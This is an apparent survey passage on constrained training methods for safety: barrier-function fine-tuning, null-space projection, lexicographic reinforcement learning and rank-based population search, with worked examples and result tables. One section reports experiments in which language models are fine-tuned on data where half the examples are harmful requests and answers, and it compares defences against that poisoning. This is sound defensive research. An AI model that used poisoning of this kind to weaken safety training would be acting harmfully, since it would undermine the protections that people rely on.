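The barrier condition from the car example can also control training, with the model's parameters in place of the car's position. *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming* (Allibhoy and Cortés, 2022) developed this idea for general optimization problems. If the method starts from a solution that meets the limit, every later solution meets it too, so a user can stop at any time and still have a valid one.

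Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, applied it to language model fine-tuning. In the notation of the original problem, with objective f, cost g and limit ε, plain gradient descent moves in the direction −∇f. They look for the direction v closest to it that satisfies

∇g·v ≤ κ(ε − g).

The left side is the rate at which v raises the cost. The right side is a constant κ times the remaining room under the limit, so the cost may rise quickly when it is far below the limit but can't rise once it reaches the limit. If the model is over the limit, the right side is negative and the cost has to fall.

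If −∇f meets the condition, it is the answer. Otherwise the answer is on the boundary of the permitted directions, which is a flat surface perpendicular to ∇g. The shortest way to reach a flat surface is straight towards it, so

v = −∇f − λ∇g

for some positive λ. Substituting this into the condition, with equality, gives

−∇f·∇g − λ‖∇g‖² = κ(ε − g),

and therefore

λ = (−∇f·∇g − κ(ε − g)) / ‖∇g‖².

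The numerator is the amount by which plain gradient descent would exceed the allowed rate of increase in the cost. When it is negative, λ is zero and the step is unchanged.

In the toy problem, the correction makes sin x approach 0.5 at a rate of κ(0.5 − sin x). The gap shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero, so x approaches π/6 from inside without crossing it. At π/6 the formula gives λ = 0.577, the correct Lagrange multiplier. Ordinary multiplier training spiraled outward on the same problem. The correction avoids this because it depends only on the current cost and gradients, and changes the step's direction instead of minimizing a weighted sum.

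Projection can still fail where the cost gradient is small. At x = π/2, the slope of sin x is zero, so no direction satisfies the condition. At x = 1.5, a step calculated to remove the whole excess would have length 7.03, more than four times the width of the interval. CPO's trust region would prevent such a large step.

### Linearization error

Real training takes steps of some size η, and a direction that is safe at the start of a step may not be safe at the end. The condition lets each step use a share ηκ of the room that the linearized cost appears to leave. This table follows two constraints for three steps, with an objective that always pushes x upward:

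| Constraint | Start | Share of room used | Cost at start | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin x ≤ 0.5 | x = 0.4 | half | 0.389 | 0.444 | 0.472 | 0.486 |
| sin x ≤ 0.5 | x = 0.4 | all | 0.389 | 0.497 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| x² ≤ 1 | x = 0.9 | half | 0.810 | 0.908 | 0.954 | 0.977 |
| x² ≤ 1 | x = 0.9 | all | 0.810 | 1.011 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The toy problem stays inside the limit even when each step uses all the room, because the graph of sin x lies below its tangent and the true value of sin x is always lower than predicted. The graph of x² lies above its tangent, so a full step overshoots. At x = 0.9, the room is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and the slope is 1.8, so the full step is 0.19/1.8 = 0.1056 and lands at x = 1.0056. This puts x² over the limit by exactly the square of the step, 0.0111. Later steps shrink the violation quickly but never remove it (the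 last two entries in the bottom row are slightly above 1).

So a full linearized step violates a convex constraint, even though convexity makes most optimization problems easier. Using half the room avoids the violation here but approaches the limit more slowly. When x starts further inside the limit, even half can be too much, because the slope of x² is small near zero and the linear approximation greatly overestimates the room.

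Entesari and Fazlyab set κ to 1/η in their experiments, so each step could go as far as the boundary of the linearized constraint. Their theory covers continuous motion with exact gradients. *Anytime-Feasible First-Order Optimization via Safe Sequential QCQP* (2025) notes that the guarantee may not hold for discrete steps, and proposes a safeguarded procedure that provably keeps every step feasible.

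The optimizer's step rule can also break the barrier condition. The appendix to *Beyond Average Safety* lists AdamW, a version of Adam, for both stages of training. Suppose the cost gradient is (3, 1) and the corrected direction is (1, −3), which leaves the cost unchanged. Adam's first step moves every parameter by the same amount, so the direction becomes (1, −1), which raises the cost. If AdamW rescales the corrected direction this way, the resulting update may not satisfy the barrier condition.

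### Minibatch noise and the buffer

Each update also relies on a small sample of safety examples, ten in these experiments. If a step uses all the room the sample appears to leave, then, ignoring curvature, it raises the true cost by ε minus the measured cost. The model therefore exceeds the limit by the amount the sample underestimated the true cost. If errors are equally likely in either direction, half of such steps exceed the limit.

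Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a buffer ρ to the measured cost, which moves the target to a point ρ inside the limit. If the errors are normally distributed, a buffer of two standard deviations cuts the share of steps that end outside from 50% to about 2%. The model then settles further inside than the limit requires, and the buffer doesn't correct errors in the direction of the cost gradient. The three hyperparameters they list for their method don't include the buffer.

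### Fine-tuning on poisoned data

Entesari and Fazlyab first trained three language models (Qwen-3.5-4B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) on 5,000 safe answers. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 examples of a task, after replacing half of the examples with harmful requests and harmful answers. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), sorting news by topic (AG News) and solving mathematics problems (GSM8K).

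They designed the constraint as a chance constraint, because a limit on average safety can hide a few severe failures. For each safety example, let z be the rise in the model's loss on the safe answer since fine-tuning began. At most 5% of examples should have a z above 0.1. A count like this changes in jumps and gives no useful gradient, so they replaced each example's 0 or 1 with a ramp that is never smaller:

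max(0, 1 + β(z − 0.1)).

The experiments use β = 10, which simplifies the ramp to 10·max(0, z). The constraint then limits the average of max(0, z) to 0.005, so the experiments constrained an average after all. This average is strict because improvement on some examples can't offset deterioration on others. If 5% of examples worsened by 0.2 and the rest stayed the same, the model would meet the original chance constraint but have twice the permitted average. The correction also gives equal weight to every example that has worsened at all, although the paper describes its method as emphasizing examples near or above the threshold.

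They compared the filter with seven other defences. Vaccine and Booster try to make the model more resistant before fine-tuning. Lisa alternates between task and safety training. SafeGrad removes conflicts between the task and safety gradients, AsFT penalizes movement away from a safety direction, and SaLoRA projects a precomputed safety direction out of every gradient. SafeLoRA projects the finished weights. Harm is the share of 700 harmful prompts for which a classifier flagged the answer. On the mathematics task, the averages over three runs were:

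| Method | 4B harm | 4B accuracy | 9B harm | 9B accuracy | Llama harm | Llama accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 43.0% | 28.0% | 43.4% | 38.0% | 55.3% | 18.5% |
| After safety training | 35.0% | 17.0% | 54.6% | 25.0% | 78.6% | 17.5% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 63.7% | 63.3% | 68.1% | 30.0% | 89.4% | 35.5% |
| Vaccine | 69.7% | 37.8% | 68.7% | 22.7% | 84.3% | 14.0% |
| Booster | 71.5% | 42.7% | 61.9% | 59.7% | 90.8% | 34.2% |
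| Lisa | 53.2% | 29.0% | 62.2% | 51.7% | 84.8% | 42.7% |
| SafeGrad | 49.5% | 54.2% | 61.3% | 31.7% | 82.4% | 35.8% |
| AsFT | 34.8% | 13.8% | 52.9% | 23.5% | 79.6% | 20.5% |
| SaLoRA | 65.6% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 25.8% | 89.5% | 33.3% |
| SafeLoRA | 35.8% | 13.5% | 50.1% | 25.8% | 77.8% | 17.3% |
| Barrier filter | 36.0% | 26.7% | 54.8% | 32.5% | 79.4% | 26.8% |

The filter kept harm close to its level before fine-tuning. Only two other methods, AsFT and SafeLoRA, did the same, and models trained with them learned less mathematics. On the two classification tasks, the filter kept harm at about the same levels, with accuracy between 90% and 99%. The filter roughly doubled the time per training step.

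Holding harm at the starting level is a modest achievement for two of the models, because safety training had already made them more harmful by this measure. Before any poisoned data appeared, harm rose from 43.4% to 54.6% in the 9B model and from 55.3% to 78.6% in Llama. The constraint applies only to changes from the safety-trained checkpoint, so it can't correct harm already present there.

The 9B model's worst answers, which a chance constraint should limit, also got worse. The 90th percentile of the classifier's harm score rose from 0.781 to 0.857 after the mathematics fine-tuning, and it also rose in the other two tasks. With less poison in the mathematics data (5% to 25%), the 4B model's harm rate ended at 39% to 40%, a few points above its starting level.

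In a further test, Entesari and Fazlyab applied the same filter to models that another defence, Antibody, had already made much safer. Harm rose by 12 to 22 percentage points in all nine combinations of model and task. One explanation they offer is that the constraint, which measures loss on a fixed set of safe answers, doesn't fully capture the extra safety it was intended to preserve. They also hadn't retuned the thresholds for the new starting models.

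They also trained the 4B model on the same constrained problem with a primal-dual method, which is faster because it folds the constraint's gradient into the ordinary backward pass:

| Task | Filter harm | Primal-dual harm | Filter accuracy | Primal-dual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 31.7% | 31.1% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| AG News | 32.4% | 34.6% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| GSM8K | 30.3% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 15.5% |

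Entesari and Fazlyab attribute the lower harm on AG News and GSM8K to the filter's guarantee of feasibility at every step. But the only large gap is the 7.7 points on GSM8K, and this comparison has no error bars. In the main experiments, the filter's harm rate on that task and model averaged 36.0%, with a standard deviation of 5.2 points over three runs, so much of the gap could be due to chance.

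### Null-space projection

The barrier filter allows the cost to rise until it reaches a limit. Null-space methods don't use a threshold. They find the directions in which an update would disturb a given behaviour and remove every component of the update along them.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use this to make a model safer without damaging its general abilities. Safety is therefore the objective here, and general ability is what the constraint protects. Consider one layer of the network, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W. They run ordinary prompts through the original model and collect the layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix K. If an update Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then

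(W + Δ)K = WK,

and the layer's output on those inputs doesn't change. If every updated layer obeys the rule, each one also passes unchanged inputs to the next, so the whole model's output on those prompts stays the same.

For example, suppose a layer has three inputs and one output, and the protected inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). If the safety gradient is (3, 4, 5), the projection turns it into (0, 0, 5). The model can still learn from the third component, and its output on the two protected inputs does not change.

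K usually has far more columns than rows, so the method, NSPO, works with the smaller matrix KKᵀ, which has the same null space. In real models almost none of its eigenvalues are exactly zero, so NSPO allows updates along every direction whose eigenvalue is at most 0.0005. These updates can slightly change the outputs on the sample, but the squared change, summed over all the sampled inputs, is at most 0.0005 times the squared size of the update.

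Niu and colleagues prove that a small enough projected step never makes the safety objective worse. The step may not improve the objective either, because if the whole safety gradient lies in protected directions, the projection removes all of it. The proof also assumes a plain gradient step, without Adam's rescaling.

They built the projection from 1,000 examples of general knowledge, mathematics and code, trained with GRPO on safety data alone, and compared NSPO with eight other methods. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the first two columns give the share of harmful requests that succeeded:

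| Method | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% | 74.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 32.3% | 38.0% | 75.3% | 44.6% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 15.0% | 57.9% | 37.2% |
| BFPO | 11.3% | 34.3% | 83.9% | 74.6% |
| NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% | 75.1% |

W-DOOR, which trains on refusals while unlearning harmful answers, was about as safe but lost a lot of mathematical ability. BFPO kept that ability, but it trained on general data as well as safety data, and it was less safe on these two tests. NSPO's largest drop on a general test was about three points, in Llama 3's instruction following. The Safe RLHF row probably doesn't represent multiplier training fairly, since the method more than doubled the attack success rate on HarmBench, whereas Dai and colleagues had found large reductions in harm, though from a less safe starting model.

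A comparison with GRPO isolates the effect of the projection better. GRPO without a KL term made the models safe but damaged their general abilities, while adding the term preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety. Niu and colleagues attribute the lost safety to the KL term pulling the model back towards its original, less safe version. NSPO avoided both losses. However, Niu and colleagues tested only one KL weight, which they report as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another.

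A limit on total change is less rigid than a ban on certain directions. In *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) set a budget for the KL divergence from the original model on general prompts. For small changes, the best update within the budget is proportional to −F⁻¹∇f, where F describes how sensitive the model's behaviour is to changes in each direction, much as H does in CPO. Sensitive directions stay available but use up more of the budget. In practice, they trained only selected layers instead of calculating this update.

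Other methods protect safety while the model learns a task. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) projects each task update so that a layer's outputs on sampled harmful prompts don't change, and also constrains the model's internal activations. *DNAlign* (2026) uses a matrix calculated from neutral prompts to project the control signals it injects while the model is running, and leaves the weights unchanged.

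### Too few examples

A null-space projection protects only the behaviour covered by its examples. In the three-input example, suppose the sample contains (1, 0, 0) but not (0, 1, 0). The projected gradient becomes (0, 4, 5), and training can change the output on the missing input. Outputs on the original sample stay the same, so developers need separate test prompts to detect the change.

Niu and colleagues varied the number of examples from 500 to 2,000. With fewer examples, the models lost more general ability but became safer, because protecting fewer directions left more freedom to improve safety. With more examples, the reverse happened. Enough varied examples would protect every direction and stop the model from learning. Raising the eigenvalue cut-off frees more directions, as using fewer examples does. Neither setting corresponds to a stated loss of ability, so developers have to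 tune both much as they would a penalty weight.

The variety of the data used to build a projection matters as well as the amount. A projection built from a mixture of knowledge, mathematics and code preserved general ability better than one built from any single subject.

Safety may need fewer examples than general ability does. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the safety-relevant part of a model's weight change occupies fewer than 20 dimensions, and that a correction within 20 dimensions restored the safety of models fine-tuned on harmful data. But this doesn't show that training can't harm a model through the other dimensions. In Entesari and Fazlyab's tests, SaLoRA projected out a safety direction calculated once from 5,000 safe examples. Its harm rates were within about three points of plain fine-tuning in all nine combinations of model and task.

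## Lexicographic objectives

A lexicographic objective lists several objectives in order of priority and compares solutions on a lower-priority objective only when they tie on every higher-priority one, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letters only when their first letters match. If safety comes first and task performance second, no gain in performance can make up for a loss of safety.

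The result depends heavily on how the top-ranked objective is formulated. In the toy problem, if the top-ranked objective is to minimize sin x, only x = 0 achieves the minimum. That leaves no ties for the second objective, cos x, to break, and cos x takes its worst value. If the top-ranked objective is instead to minimize max(0, sin x − 0.5), every x from 0 to π/6 ties at zero, and minimizing cos x among these gives the right answer, π/6.

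Ranking the excess first gives the same solution as the constrained problem whenever a feasible solution exists, and it still gives an answer when none exists. If the limit on sin x were −0.1, no x in the interval would meet it, and the solution would be x = 0, which violates the limit least.

### Why no finite weight is enough

Suppose the first objective is to minimize x² and the second is to maximize x, with x between 0 and 1. The lexicographic answer is x = 0. The weighted sum c·x² − x has its minimum at x = 1/(2c), which is 0.05 for a weight of 10 and 0.005 for a weight of 100. The minimum never reaches 0 because x² is almost flat near zero, as with squared penalties.

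A weight is guaranteed to enforce the ranking only if it exceeds the largest possible gain in performance divided by the smallest possible difference in safety. Such a weight exists if there are finitely many solutions, but not if differences in safety can be arbitrarily small.

More elaborate scores can't represent the full ranking either. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) points out that no single-number score can preserve the lexicographic order of the points in a square. Each level of safety would need its own interval of scores for the different levels of performance, and these intervals couldn't overlap. Each interval would therefore contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are more safety levels than fractions.

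A single score works if the first objective is a yes-or-no question. A developer can compress all task values into the range from 0 to 1 and subtract 2 from the score of every forbidden action. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) similarly uses a compressing function so that permission takes precedence over an agent's own value for an action.

### Learning from ranked rewards

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) introduces two families of algorithms. The first learns a separate Q-function for each reward. Each Q-function estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. To choose an action, the algorithm keeps those whose value for the first-ranked reward is within a tolerance τ of the best. From these, it keeps the ones whose value for the second-ranked reward is within τ of the best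 remaining, and so on down the list.

For example, suppose three actions have safety values of −0.10, −0.10 and −0.30, and task values of 2, 5 and 9. With a small tolerance, the algorithm rejects the third action because its safety value is too low, then chooses the second because it has the higher task value of the remaining two. The algorithm applies the same filter when it estimates future task rewards, so the estimates exclude rewards that depend on taking unsafe actions later.

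Skalse and colleagues prove that this method converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

- The numbers of states and actions are finite.
- Rewards are bounded.
- Later rewards are discounted, or every policy eventually ends the episode.
- Learning rates shrink at a suitable pace, and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- The tolerance is positive but smaller than any difference between the true values of two actions.

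Read literally, the last condition rules out exact ties, the only case in which the second objective matters. The proof needs only a tolerance smaller than every non-zero difference. But the smallest such difference is unknown before training, so Skalse and colleagues also prove a weaker result for any tolerance τ. In the long run, the first-ranked total falls short of its optimum by at most τ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 0.05 at each decision can add up to a loss of 5. The second-ranked reward has the same bound, but lower-ranked rewards have none.

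The second family of algorithms uses policy gradients. It improves the first objective quickly and the second more slowly, and uses Lagrange multipliers to keep the first within a shrinking tolerance of the level it has reached. The developer doesn't have to know in advance how safe the system can be, because training finds that level. If the underlying algorithm finds a local optimum for a single reward, the ranked version is guaranteed to find a local lexicographic optimum, and the same holds for global optima, up to errors from the limits of the networks. Neither family guarantees safety during learning.

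### Comparison with constrained methods

Skalse and colleagues compared their algorithms with three others, running each one ten times per task. RCPO limits the average cost, VaR_AC limits the probability of a high cost, and AproPO sets bounds on both reward and cost.

In the first task, an agent balances a pole on a cart and incurs a cost if the cart leaves a safe region. Every method except VaR_AC learned a fairly safe policy. Of these, the value-based lexicographic method earned the most reward, roughly matching algorithms that ignore cost. The two lexicographic policy gradient methods reduced the cost more and earned the least reward.

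The second task is a large grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moves in a random direction on a tenth of its steps. The value-based method was the safest but earned no reward. One likely reason is that random moves give almost every route a slightly different risk, so few actions tie on safety. The lexicographic policy gradient methods earned the highest reward and were about as safe as RCPO and VaR_AC.

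The third task is driving through a busy intersection. All the methods crashed about as often as an agent acting at random, but they still learned to earn more reward. Skalse and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because the lexicographic methods moved on to the second objective when the first proved too hard. This behaviour is of doubtful value when the first objective is a safety constraint, because the car learns to cross the intersection without learning to avoid collisions.

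These results don't show which method handles a given limit best, because the lexicographic methods were set up to minimize the cost, while the others were set up to meet a limit.

### Thresholds and the Bellman equation

*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes two ways to loosen a strict ranking of objectives. The first is a threshold, an absolute level beyond which improvement stops counting, such as arriving within 30 minutes. The second is slack, an allowed shortfall from the best achievable result, such as taking at most 20% longer than the fastest route.

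Thresholds cause trouble for Q-learning, which relies on the Bellman optimality equation:

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

In the equation, an action's value is the immediate reward r plus the discounted value of the best action a′ in the next state s′. This assumes that the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there. Suppose a robot may incur a total cost of at most 25 in an episode, and it reaches a shortcut that costs 10. It should take the shortcut if it has incurred a cost of 5 so far, but not if it has incurred 20. The Q-function has only one value for the shortcut, so it can't be right in both cases. Adding the cost so far to the state would fix this but make the problem larger.

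Allowing slack at each decision has its own problem, which Tercan and Prabhu demonstrate in a small maze. The agent's first objective is to reach the goal, and its second is to avoid bad tiles. The direct route takes two steps and crosses a bad tile, while a detour that avoids bad tiles takes four. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and each step of delay multiplies this value by 0.9.

At the start, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.729, so the detour counts as a tie only if the slack is at least 0.171. On the last tile before the goal, finishing is worth 1 and waiting one step is worth 0.9, so a slack of 0.171 makes those tie too. Waiting touches no bad tiles, so the agent then has no reason to finish. If the discount factor is above about 0.62, no uniform slack can allow the detour and still make the agent finish, and developers usually set the discount factor close to 1.

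Tercan and Prabhu's Lexicographic Projection Algorithm uses gradients instead of Q-functions. It improves the highest-ranked objective that is still below its threshold, but first adjusts the update direction to protect the objectives ranked above it. Ordinary projection would leave the direction at right angles to a protected objective's gradient, and a finite step could still worsen that objective, as with linearized constraints. The algorithm therefore keeps the direction within 90° − Δ of each protected gradient.

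For example, suppose the protected gradient is (1, 0) and the new objective's gradient is (−1, 1). Ordinary projection gives (0, 1). With Δ = 10°, the result is (0.14, 0.80), which slightly improves the protected objective. For smooth, concave objectives and small enough steps, the paper proves that the current objective rises and the higher-ranked ones don't fall, until no sufficiently safe direction remains.

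In two mazes of a kind that thresholded Q-learning fails to solve, the new algorithm found policies with a 90% success rate in 7 of 10 runs on one and 4 of 10 on the other. In a third task, the agent had to find the right leaf of a tree according to six ranked objectives. Thresholded Q-learning and ordinary projection both failed, and the new algorithm succeeded only with a suitable Δ. Tercan and Prabhu built it on REINFORCE, a simple and noisy policy gradient method, and expect a steadier one to help.

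### Removing forbidden actions

Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023), in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*, enforce the ranking by removing actions. For each higher-ranked subtask i, let c_i be 1 if an action's value is within a chosen slack of the best and 0 otherwise. The combined value of an action is

Q(s, a) = Σ ln c_i(s, a) + Q_n(s, a),

where Q_n is the value for the lowest-ranked subtask. Since ln 1 = 0, a permitted action keeps its ordinary value. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a forbidden action has no chance of selection, however well it would serve the last subtask. This single score doesn't contradict the argument against finite weights, because the penalty is infinite and the slack has turned each higher-ranked objective into a yes-or-no question.

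Training starts with the highest-ranked subtask alone and then adds the others in order, each restricted to the actions that the earlier ones permit. In one experiment, several methods were trained first to avoid an obstacle and then to reach a goal behind it. Only this method had no collisions during the second stage. A version with an ordinary negative reward for forbidden actions did collide. The method received less reward on the goal task than some of the other methods, which took shortcuts through the obstacle.

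The protection is no more reliable than the learned Q-function that determines which actions are forbidden. Rietz and colleagues also note that developers must set the slack by hand, on the scale of learned values that can be hard to estimate.

In *LexiSafe*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rank safety above reward in systems that learn only from recorded data. Each update first lowers the safety cost and then raises the reward, with a multiplier to stop the second step from undoing the first. They report fewer violations and better task performance than constrained methods for the same setting. Their theory bounds the cost of the policy from the first phase and the reward of the policy from the second, but not the cost of the second policy, which is the one a team would deploy. They instead assume that reward training preserves the safety already learned.

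### How much slack to allow

Estimated costs almost never tie exactly. Suppose two policies have the same true cost but measured costs of 0.201 and 0.204. Without slack, the optimizer chooses the first policy because of noise, regardless of task performance. If each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.018, a slack of 0.05 is needed to recognize a true tie 95% of the time.

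A threshold reduces the problem, because all policies measured below the limit have an excess of exactly zero. Noise still matters near the limit, which is where the best solution usually is. But slack added to a threshold moves the limit, as the last row shows for the toy problem:

| First objective to minimize | Slack | Resulting x | sin x | cos x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sin x | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
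| sin x | 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.999 |
| sin x | 0.5 | 0.524 | 0.50 | 0.866 |
| max(0, sin x − 0.5) | 0 | 0.524 | 0.50 | 0.866 |
| max(0, sin x − 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.582 | 0.55 | 0.835 |

A slack of 0.05 raises the effective limit from 0.50 to 0.55, and the second objective uses all of it. To keep sin x at or below 0.5 with that slack, a developer would have to set the threshold at 0.45.

The effect of slack also depends on what it is measured from. Suppose three policies have costs of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.58, and the higher-cost ones perform better. With a slack of 0.05, the second ties with the first on cost and is preferred for its performance, and the third is preferred to the second for the same reason. But the first is preferred to the third, because their costs differ by more than the slack, so the preferences form a cycle. A training run that compares each new policy only with the previous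 one could drift far past the limit in small steps. Skalse and colleagues prevent this by defining slack relative to the best achievable value.

Some developers might want the slack to shrink as estimates improve. Skalse and colleagues warn that if it shrinks faster than the estimates converge, the algorithm can permanently exclude actions that truly tie, which wrongly narrows the choice of actions for the lower-ranked objective.

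### The axiomatic case and the refusal to trade

In 1947, von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, the person ranks gambles by their average utility, where utility is a single number. Completeness requires that the person can compare any two gambles, and transitivity requires that the comparisons never go in a circle. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. Continuity requires that if p is better than q and q is better than r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q. Hausner proved in 1954 that without continuity, utility becomes a list of numbers compared lexicographically.

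Shakerinava and colleagues justify giving up continuity with an axiom they call Safety First. Under this axiom, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a gamble worse than every safe gamble. Continuity then fails, because no mixture of a wonderful outcome and this catastrophe can be exactly as good as a mediocre but safe outcome. They prove that, if the other axioms hold and continuity still applies among safe gambles, two numbers are enough to rank all gambles, first the probability of avoiding the catastrophe and then, for equally safe options, an ordinary utility.

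Strict rankings also keep some convenient features of ordinary reinforcement learning. If every objective is discounted, a single deterministic policy is optimal from every starting state, and it can be found by choosing the action with the best list of values in each state. In a constrained decision process, by contrast, the best policy may have to randomize and may depend on where the agent starts. The theorem for discounted objectives doesn't directly cover the Safety First model, because that model doesn't discount the probability of staying safe.

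The main objection to a strict ranking is that it sacrifices any amount of task performance for even the smallest safety gain. Suppose a self-driving car can shorten a trip from 60 minutes to 20 by raising the risk of a fatal crash from 1.000 to 1.001 in a million. Under a strict ranking, the car takes the 60-minute trip, and if staying parked is safer still, it never leaves. Since few real policies carry exactly the same risk, task performance would hardly ever affect the choice. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that lexicographic objectives suit only cases where the objectives can't be traded off, and that such cases may be less common in practice.

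Slack and thresholds allow some trade, but they also weaken the axiomatic case. Slack can violate transitivity, as the circle of three policies above shows. A threshold on average cost violates independence. With a limit of 25, a policy with a cost of 0 and a reward of 1 ranks above one with a cost of 50 and a reward of 10. If each is mixed equally with a policy that has no cost and no reward, the averages become a cost of 0 with a reward of 0.5, and a cost of 25 with a reward of 5. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the second now ranks higher because it has more reward. The axioms therefore support strict rankings better than they support the looser versions that developers can train, but strict rankings are hard to use with noisy estimates and small risks.

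### Conditional rewards in language models

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use a related method for language models. They trained models to solve mathematics problems correctly in at most 4,000 tokens, with one reward for correct answers and another for short ones. Brevity is much easier to learn than correctness, and the models learned it first while their accuracy fell. Lowering the weight on the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased the share of long answers.

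Their solution gives the length reward only if the answer is also correct. With equal weights, this changes the total reward as follows:

| Answer | Separate rewards | Conditional length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

With the conditional reward, every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, for any positive weight on length. But training maximizes the average score, so a less accurate model can still outscore a more accurate one. A model that is always correct but long-winded averages 1, while a model that is correct 60% of the time and always brief averages 1.2.

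Liu and colleagues tested both versions on a model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO and with GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately. These are the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

| Training | Length reward | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO | Separate | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO | Conditional | 53.3% | 29.2% |
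| GDPO | Separate | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO | Conditional | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The conditional reward raised accuracy with both methods, and with GDPO the model became more accurate than it was before training. It also increased violations of the length limit from one in 500 answers to about one in eight, as expected when correctness ranks above length. A developer who wanted to protect a safety limit would instead have to reward helpfulness only when the answer is safe.

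## Rank-based population search

A population method samples many candidate models, tests them all and uses the best ones to decide where to sample next. In a common version, the cross-entropy method, the candidates come from a normal distribution with an adjustable mean and spread. Each generation has four steps:

1. Sample candidates from the distribution.
2. Run each candidate and measure its reward and cost.
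3. Rank the candidates and keep the top few, known as elites.
4. Fit a new mean and spread to the elites, then repeat.

A candidate can be a full set of policy parameters or a planned sequence of actions. None of the steps needs a gradient, so the cost can be anything a program can measure at the end of an episode, such as whether a robot ever entered a forbidden area. The constraint usually takes effect in the third step, through the ranking rule.

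### What a ranking ignores

Suppose one generation produces these five candidates, and the cost limit is 25:

| Candidate | Reward | Cost | Excess over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 70 | 22 | 0 |
| C | 90 | 27 | 2 |
| D | 120 | 60 | 35 |
| E | 20 | 35 | 10 |

The simplest rule ranks candidates by reward minus a weight times the excess. Runarsson and Yao (2000) point out in *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* that the weight affects rank-based selection only by changing the order of the candidates. C earns 20 more reward than B but exceeds the limit by 2, so C ranks above B when the weight is below 10 and below B when it is above 10. A and C swap places at a weight of 20.

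Below a weight of about 0.91, the order is the same as for reward alone (D, C, B, A, E). Above 20, it is B, A, C, E, D, so a weight of 20,000 has the same effect as a weight of 21. In gradient training, the larger weight could make the updates far noisier. But these thresholds depend on the current candidates, so a weight that balances reward and compliance in one generation may have no effect in the next. *Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, a later chapter by the same researchers, concludes that different penalty methods are equivalent to different selection schemes.

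Rules that use only order don't need a weight, so nobody has to decide how much reward a collision is worth. They give the same ranking if every reward doubles, but they lose information about severity. D would still be last in the compliance-first order if its cost were 600 instead of 60. One rule, from *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023), ranks candidates by the number of constraints they violate, then by total violation and finally by reward. A robot that exceeds one limit by 40 ranks above a robot that exceeds two limits by 0.1 each.

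### Feasibility first

Kalyanmoy Deb published a widely used ranking rule in 2000. It places every feasible candidate above every infeasible one, then orders feasible candidates by reward, highest first, and infeasible ones by violation, smallest first. The five candidates rank B, A, C, E, D under this rule.

This is the same order as a lexicographic objective with the excess ranked first, so it also solves the toy problem. The elites pull the population towards π/6 from inside the limit. The rule also works from x = π/2, where the cost gradient is zero and both multipliers and projection get stuck, because the ranking only requires a difference between candidates, and one sampled at x = 1.4 has a measurably lower cost than one at 1.5.

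### Stochastic ranking

Runarsson and Yao wanted some infeasible candidates to survive. Their procedure puts the candidates in random order, then repeatedly sweeps down the list, comparing neighbours and swapping them if the second is better. It compares two feasible neighbours by reward. It compares any other pair by reward with probability P_f, and otherwise by the size of their violations. It stops after a sweep without swaps, or after as many sweeps as there are candidates.

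With P_f = 0.45 and a starting order of A, B, C, D, E, the first sweep might go like this:

| Comparison | Decided by | Winner | New order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Reward (both feasible) | B | B, A, C, D, E |
| A and C | Reward (by chance) | C | B, C, A, D, E |
| A and D | Violation (by chance) | A | B, C, A, D, E |
| D and E | Violation (by chance) | E | B, C, A, E, D |

The next sweep has about a 14% chance of changing nothing, in which case this order is final. If the method keeps two elites, they are B and C, although C is over the limit. Different random draws could give a different order. Setting P_f to zero ranks feasible candidates first, and setting it above 0.5 makes the procedure favour reward over compliance.

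### The constrained cross-entropy method

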